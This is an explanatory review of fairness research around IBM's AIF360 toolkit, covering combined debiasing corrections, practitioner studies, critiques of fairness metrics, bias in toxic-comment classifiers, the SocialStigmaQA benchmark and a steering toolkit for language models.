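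A critic could therefore say that the researchers should predict health directly instead of aiming for equal rates of high spending. If Black patients are sicker on average, a fair program might select them at a much higher rate than White patients.

Singh and Ramamurthy largely agree. They write that it is "obviously preferable" to use measures of health and need, but that "various parties remain focused on expense". Since these parties will keep predicting costs, it is better for them to do so with less bias.

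This is a good answer for an analyst whose employer insists on predicting costs. It is much weaker for a team that can choose what to predict, and a team with enough control to reweigh its training data may well have that choice. The survey contains diagnoses and health ratings, so the data for a better target were available. Hospital stays and emergency visits are another option. Singh and Ramamurthy describe them as somewhat better proxies than spending, and also planned to look for racial bias in models that predict them.

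In more recent work on the same survey, *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2026), Ou, He and colleagues estimated how much the spending gaps between racial groups would change if the groups were alike in respects such as health or insurance. Socioeconomic status and health contributed most to the gaps. Insurance also mattered, particularly for Hispanic people, and part of the gap remained unexplained. Spending therefore reflects both health and ability to pay. Reweighing can't separate the two, because it gives every Black high spender the same weight, whatever the reason for the spending.

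### Does a second correction help?

A team with full access could correct the data, the training and the outputs together. Nagireddy and colleagues tested nine pipelines, most of which combined two or three corrections, on seven datasets with six types of model. They recorded the results after each step. Most of the results they present are for XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting.

Whether another correction helped depended mainly on how unfair the model was initially. Some models started with a disparate impact ratio below 0.6 and were still below 0.8 after pre-processing. For these, adding reject option classification improved fairness every time, while adding an in-processing method did not. Other models also started below 0.6, but pre-processing alone brought them close to 1, and a further correction often left them substantially biased against the privileged group. When the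 ratio started above 0.6, pre-processing was usually enough and further steps made little difference.

Pipelines without pre-processing were less predictable. One such pipeline combined reject option classification with grid search reduction, an in-processing method that searches for the most accurate model that meets a fairness constraint. The combination made models fairer on the German credit, census income and American mortgage data, but greatly overcorrected on the Portuguese bank's marketing data and the East African bank account data.

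Nagireddy and colleagues also found that explanations got worse, judging them with LIME much as the 2021 study had. Reweighing alone did the least harm, and each additional step tended to do more. The researchers tested only ten people from each dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In one of their examples, which uses the COMPAS data, a defendant being Black made the original model slightly more likely to predict reoffending. After reweighing, it made the model less likely to predict reoffending, and the effect was larger than before. Each later correction strengthened this effect. The model became fairer between groups by relying more on race, rather than by making race irrelevant.

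Nagireddy and colleagues concluded that no combination of corrections is ideal in general. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022). They worked independently of IBM but used IBM's AIF360 toolkit. They tested nine single corrections and 50 combinations on four datasets, all with logistic regression. Two corrections were fairer than one more often than not, but a single correction was fairer in 44% of comparisons. Three were no fairer than two and predicted worse 75% of the time. Ghai and colleagues therefore suggest that teams typically use two.

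That advice looks too general beside the 2023 results, in which a second correction worsened some models that the first had already fixed. In Ghai and colleagues' own rankings, the results also depended heavily on which methods were combined. One combination of three methods, ending in reject option classification, appeared among the ten best more often than any other. The same combination with equalized odds post-processing as its last step appeared most often among the ten worst.

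Newer studies don't strongly support combining methods either. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, tried pairs of corrections on the German credit data. The highest accuracy with a single protected attribute, 70%, came from a pair whose methods scored 65% and 49% alone. Another pair, whose methods scored 61% and 49% alone, scored only 37% together. The method that acted last tended to dominate. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), combining in-processing with post-processing usually gave a result between those of the two methods alone.

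The evidence favors starting with one correction, usually reweighing if the team can change the data and wants parity, and measuring the result on people who weren't in the training data. A second correction is worth trying if the model is still very unfair. The team should also look at each group's results separately, because a gap between groups can narrow even when errors increase. In the census data, Ghai and colleagues found 13 corrections or combinations that narrowed the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates, meaning the share of high earners whom the model classed as low earners. Ten of the 13 raised that rate for men, for women or for both.

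## Do open-source tools bring fairness into company practice, and what do they leave undone?

A company can choose a sensible fairness metric and correction but have no easy way to run them. Bellamy and colleagues reported that in 2018 even fairness experts found it hard to work out how and when to use each published method, and that most of the burden fell on developers. They built AIF360 to put these methods into one free package, hoping to help move fairness algorithms from research into industry and give researchers a common place to share and compare their work.

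The package follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a Python library that many data scientists already use, so that it is easy to adopt. A command called *fit* learns from the data, *transform* returns an altered dataset, and *predict* returns a model's decisions. With reweighing, for example, *fit* calculates the weights and *transform* attaches them to the records. Every correction takes in a dataset and returns a new one, so a developer can swap one correction for another with few changes to the code. Each new dataset also keeps a link to the previous version and details of the algorithm that changed it, so a team can trace the changes to its data.

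The team chose the Apache 2.0 license, which lets companies use and modify the code in commercial products. Bellamy and colleagues point out that the license of Aequitas, another fairness toolkit, did not allow commercial use. The team also wrote tutorials that companies could adapt. The first three covered credit scoring, medical spending and sorting photographs of faces by gender.

Outside contributions were central to IBM Research's plan for AIF360, which it hoped would become "the hub of a flourishing community". Only one of the papers behind the first release was IBM's own. Automatic tests check each proposed change, so a newcomer's code is less likely to break anything. Within days of the release, a fairness researcher offered to add his group's algorithm, and he later told the team that the code was easy to follow. Bellamy and colleagues found this encouraging but acknowledged that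 they could not generalize from one user.

### The toolkit today

IBM moved AIF360 to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source AI projects, in July 2020, according to LF AI's project page. LF AI (2020) welcomed it that September, along with IBM's toolkits for explaining models and defending them against attacks. By July 2024 the defense toolkit had graduated from incubation, but LF AI & Data, as the host is now called, still listed AIF360 as incubating.

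The latest release is version 0.6.1, dated April 8, 2024 on piwheels' *aif360* page. A copy of the Ecosyste.ms package record from April 2026 listed nothing newer. The installation instructions cover Python 3.8 to 3.11, so a team using a newer Python version may have trouble.

Development of the toolkit has almost stopped. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page shows two changes to the code in the year to around mid-2025. It counts 358 changes in total by 72 people, including 160 by Samuel Hoffman, one of the toolkit's original authors, and three by Singh. The Linux Foundation gives a much higher figure of 389 contributors from 48 organizations, probably because it includes people who took part without changing the code.

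The hope for outside contributions partly came true. According to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes*, the main new feature, a tool for finding subgroups that a model treats unfairly, came from a first-time contributor. But one person did nearly half the work, which is a weak basis for a toolkit that companies are supposed to rely on.

People still use AIF360. Ecosyste.ms recorded about 21,600 downloads in a single month, and about 100 public code repositories depended on it. These figures are weak evidence of company use, though, because they include students, researchers and automated installations. One small sign of corporate use is that Oracle's *Release Notes* for its own fairness library mention replacing a component from AIF360 in April 2024. This suggests that Oracle found the toolkit useful enough to build on, but later preferred its own code.

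### What practitioners did with it

Better evidence comes from Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. They watched eleven people from industry work with AIF360 and Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that Microsoft started. All eleven had met fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. The researchers picked these two because an earlier review by Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh had rated them among the most useful and best documented. (Jatinder Singh is at the University of Cambridge and is a different person from Moninder Singh.)

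Each participant first built a model to predict how students in Portuguese secondary schools would perform, so that teachers could direct tutoring to those who needed it. In an hour-long interview, they then explored both toolkits for about half an hour and used one to check and correct their model, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers also ran an anonymous survey. Fifty-six people completed at least one section, but only 21 finished it.

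The participants made some basic mistakes. Nine of the eleven assumed sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring columns for sensitive attributes. None of the seven considered that other columns might reveal the same information. Most participants copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what a particular metric or protected attribute would imply.

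The toolkits also influenced which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Only two of the eleven objected to basing this choice on the software. A survey respondent had a similar problem at work, where AIF360 was hard to apply to many of the company's models because they did not make yes-or-no predictions.

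Bellamy and colleagues were right that a familiar interface matters. Ten of the eleven participants said a toolkit had to fit into their existing work before their company would adopt it. But eight of them praised Fairlearn, rather than AIF360, for resembling scikit-learn. This may be because AIF360 requires users to convert their data into its own dataset format. Participants liked other things about AIF360, including its breadth, references to research and well-organized code.

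AIF360 also seems useful for teaching. In the survey, 32 of 39 people said they would explore a fairness toolkit to learn the concepts and terminology. IBM also hoped a community would form around AIF360, but Deng and colleagues report that engineers mainly used its 1,220-member channel on the messaging service Slack to ask about syntax errors and other bugs.

This study can't show whether the toolkits made anyone's model fairer, because it had no comparison group and did not measure the results. It was also small, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts. Having half an hour with two unfamiliar toolkits may have encouraged people to copy code. But 14 of 24 survey respondents said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work, so the study's setup was probably not the only reason for the copying.

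The advertising firm Mindshare gives a more favorable account in IBM's *Advertising Playbook for AI Fairness 360* (2022), which does not name Singh. Mindshare reports that AIF360 improved the disparate impact between men and women sixfold in a model of who would buy a product, while accuracy stayed within 1.8% of the original. It does not give the ratio before or after, so the model could still fail the four-fifths rule, as it would if the ratio rose from 0.1 to 0.6.

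### What the metrics leave out

Better tutorials could fix some of these problems. Andrew Selbst and four co-authors raised a more basic objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, also co-wrote the paper on worldviews that the AIF360 team cites.

Their argument starts from abstraction, the habit of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. Abstraction makes software reusable, but fairness depends on the whole social setting, including the people who act on a model's output, so a method that treats fairness as a property of the model leaves out much of what matters. For example, a court's risk scores could have equal error rates for two groups while judges followed high scores more often for one group than the other. AIF360 wouldn't detect this difference if the court gave it only the scores.

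Selbst and colleagues describe several "traps" that follow from this habit. One is assuming that a method made for one setting will work in another. Another is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness, when fairness also depends on procedure and context, and people can reasonably disagree about it. A third is assuming that the solution must be technical. A school, for example, might do better to hire more tutors than to predict which students need them.

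The behavior that Deng and colleagues observed fits this argument. Participants copied tutorial code into a school problem and changed the problem to suit the software. The common interface probably makes such mistakes easier, because a developer can move a method from lending to education without learning much about either. This is awkward for the AIF360 team because the same interface also helps adoption.

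Bellamy and colleagues had already conceded part of the point in 2018, when they called fairness a "context-dependent social construct that defies simple definition". They wrote that AIF360's metrics concern distributive justice (who in a society receives which benefits) and "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". They suggested that future versions could also cover compensatory justice (whether people receive fair compensation for harm).

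This concession answers the charge that the team mistook its formulas for fairness itself, but not the other objections. The team's proposed remedy, measuring more kinds of justice, is still technical. The concession doesn't help a company decide whether to build a model at all, or whether the model predicts the right thing, which was the problem with healthcare spending. It also doesn't address procedure, such as whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation or appeal.

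The team could reasonably reply that the alternative in many companies is no check at all. Of 31 survey respondents in Deng and colleagues' study, five said their organization had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none, and 11 weren't sure. In a company with no process, even a crude metric might reveal a problem that nobody would otherwise notice. But someone then has to act on the result, and respondents were almost evenly split on whether their organization would provide enough time and resources for that.

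The 2025 interviews by Boufaied and colleagues and *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) suggest that many teams still have no deliberate way of choosing a fairness metric. A toolkit can calculate a metric, but the company still has to decide who chooses it and who has the authority to delay a launch.

Deng and colleagues recommend that toolkits warn users about common mistakes, produce reports that non-engineers can read, and prompt teams to consider whether to use machine learning at all. A warning would probably have helped the seven participants who tried to fix bias by dropping columns. The prompt is less promising, because the developer who sees it often has no power to cancel the project.

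### From tables to toxic text

Singh's later work applies the same approach to language models. The older metrics still work when a model sorts text into categories. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), Baldini, Wei, Singh and colleagues trained 14 language models to detect toxic comments. They compared errors on comments that mention religion, race or gender with errors on comments that don't. If a model wrongly flags harmless comments about religion, it may silence religious people. They measured unfairness as the larger of the two gaps in equalized odds, so 0 is ideal.

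They found that fairness could vary more than accuracy when they changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On one dataset of social media posts, the largest model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 while its fairness gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. On a much larger dataset of comments on news articles, fairness gaps varied by up to 0.05. A model's number of parameters had little to do with its fairness.

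A team that trains a model once, or keeps the most accurate of several runs, could therefore end up with an unusually unfair model by chance. A simple precaution is to train with several random seeds, compare the fairness of the resulting models, and check the chosen one on new data.

Baldini and colleagues also tested corrections that change only a model's outputs. AIF360's equalized odds post-processing, which had little effect in the 2018 test on tables of personal data, reduced the gap substantially in this study, with some loss of accuracy. A newer method cut the gap for religion from 0.18 to 0.08 in one popular model. Both methods ran in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop, whereas training a large model took up to 24 hours on specialized hardware. This is good evidence that some of the older methods remain useful, at least for classification. It does not show whether the models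 were fair to different groups of writers, because the data recorded what each comment mentioned and not who wrote it.

### Measuring stigma in generated answers

A chatbot's answer to an open question usually can't be checked against a recorded outcome, so error rates are of little use. *SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023), which Singh co-wrote, instead uses questions for which one answer would indicate prejudice. The questions are based on a published list of 93 stigmas in the United States, which range from facial scars and living in a trailer park to drug dealing.

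The researchers wrote 37 short scenarios, such as a job interview or a lease renewal, and inserted each of the 93 stigmas into each one. A typical question describes a job candidate, mentions the stigma and asks whether to hire them. The ideal answer is that one can't tell without more information. A second version adds that the candidate is a perfect fit, so the model should say yes, and a third adds that the person asking is unsure what to do. The three versions make 10,323 questions, and another 37 with no stigma bring the total to 10,360.

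The team tested two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2. Between 45% and 59% of answers were biased, depending on the model and on whether the team asked it to reason step by step. But the control questions show that part of this figure is unrelated to stigma. The table gives the share of Flan-T5's answers that counted as biased on the basic version of each question.

| Biased answer | How the model answered | No stigma mentioned | Stigma mentioned |
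|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (as in "Should I hire them?") | Directly | 22% | 84% |
| "No" | Step by step | 12% | 59% |
| "Yes" (as in "Shall I refuse to treat them?") | Directly | 0% | 7% |
| "Yes" | Step by step | 36% | 49% |

In the first two rows, mentioning a stigma made the model far more likely to advise against the person. In the last row, the model gave the "biased" answer 36% of the time even when the question included no stigma, so most of the 49% may reflect a general tendency to say yes. The controls include only 37 questions, so these baselines are rough. Nagireddy and colleagues say it is an open question how to adjust bias scores for such tendencies.

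The choice of stigmas also affects the result. The models were most biased about subjects such as sex offenses, drug dealing and HIV, and less biased where the stigma referred directly to race or gender. This supports the researchers' view that audits should go beyond the usual protected attributes. But hesitating about a sex offender or a drug dealer is not always prejudice, and Nagireddy and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations are problematic. For instance, the law may forbid hiring certain drug users. The overall percentage therefore probably overstates prejudice, although this does not explain the bias about a stigma such as HIV.

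Chance affected these results, as it did with the toxic-text models. A different random seed could change the share of biased answers by more than ten percentage points. Nagireddy and colleagues also read 600 step-by-step answers and found some whose reasoning contradicted the conclusion. In one, the reasoning gave grounds for refusing to treat a fundamentalist Christian, but the final answer to whether to refuse was "no", which an automatic count records as unbiased.

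The benchmark did reach company practice in one sense. The researchers wrote that IBM was already using the data to improve its own models. They reported "promising results" but gave no figures.

### The same model for steering

In 2026 Singh and his colleagues released another toolkit, *AI Steerability 360*. Steering means adjusting a language model's behavior with lightweight methods, for example to make it flatter users less. The toolkit groups these methods by whether they act on the prompt, the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, or the selection of its output words.

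Much of the design repeats AIF360's. Developers apply every method through a common interface, with a *steer* command for any training and a *generate* command to produce text. The code works with models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them, just as AIF360 followed scikit-learn. It has the same Apache 2.0 license, and its creators also invite outside contributions. They cite the 2023 study of combined fairness corrections as a precedent for examining how steering methods interact. In one test, two methods together gave a better balance of truthful and informative answers than either did alone.

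The toolkit puts more emphasis on side effects. In one experiment, the researchers steered a small model to pay more attention to its instructions. Moderate steering worked best. With stronger steering, the model followed instructions less well and the quality of its answers kept falling. A developer can use the toolkit to test several strengths and find such a point, though the researchers say finding the best settings remains difficult.

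Miehling, Singh and their co-authors write that there is no agreement yet on how to specify the target behavior, or who should specify it. They think the toolkit can help clarify that decision. It can show whether steering a model toward a given target makes it worse in other respects, but a company still has to decide whose idea of good behavior to use, just as a lender has to choose a worldview before it can choose a metric. They also warn that users may miss side effects they did not think to measure. For example, a company that steered its chatbot to be less flattering would not learn that the chatbot's advice about people with HIV had become worse unless it tested for that too.
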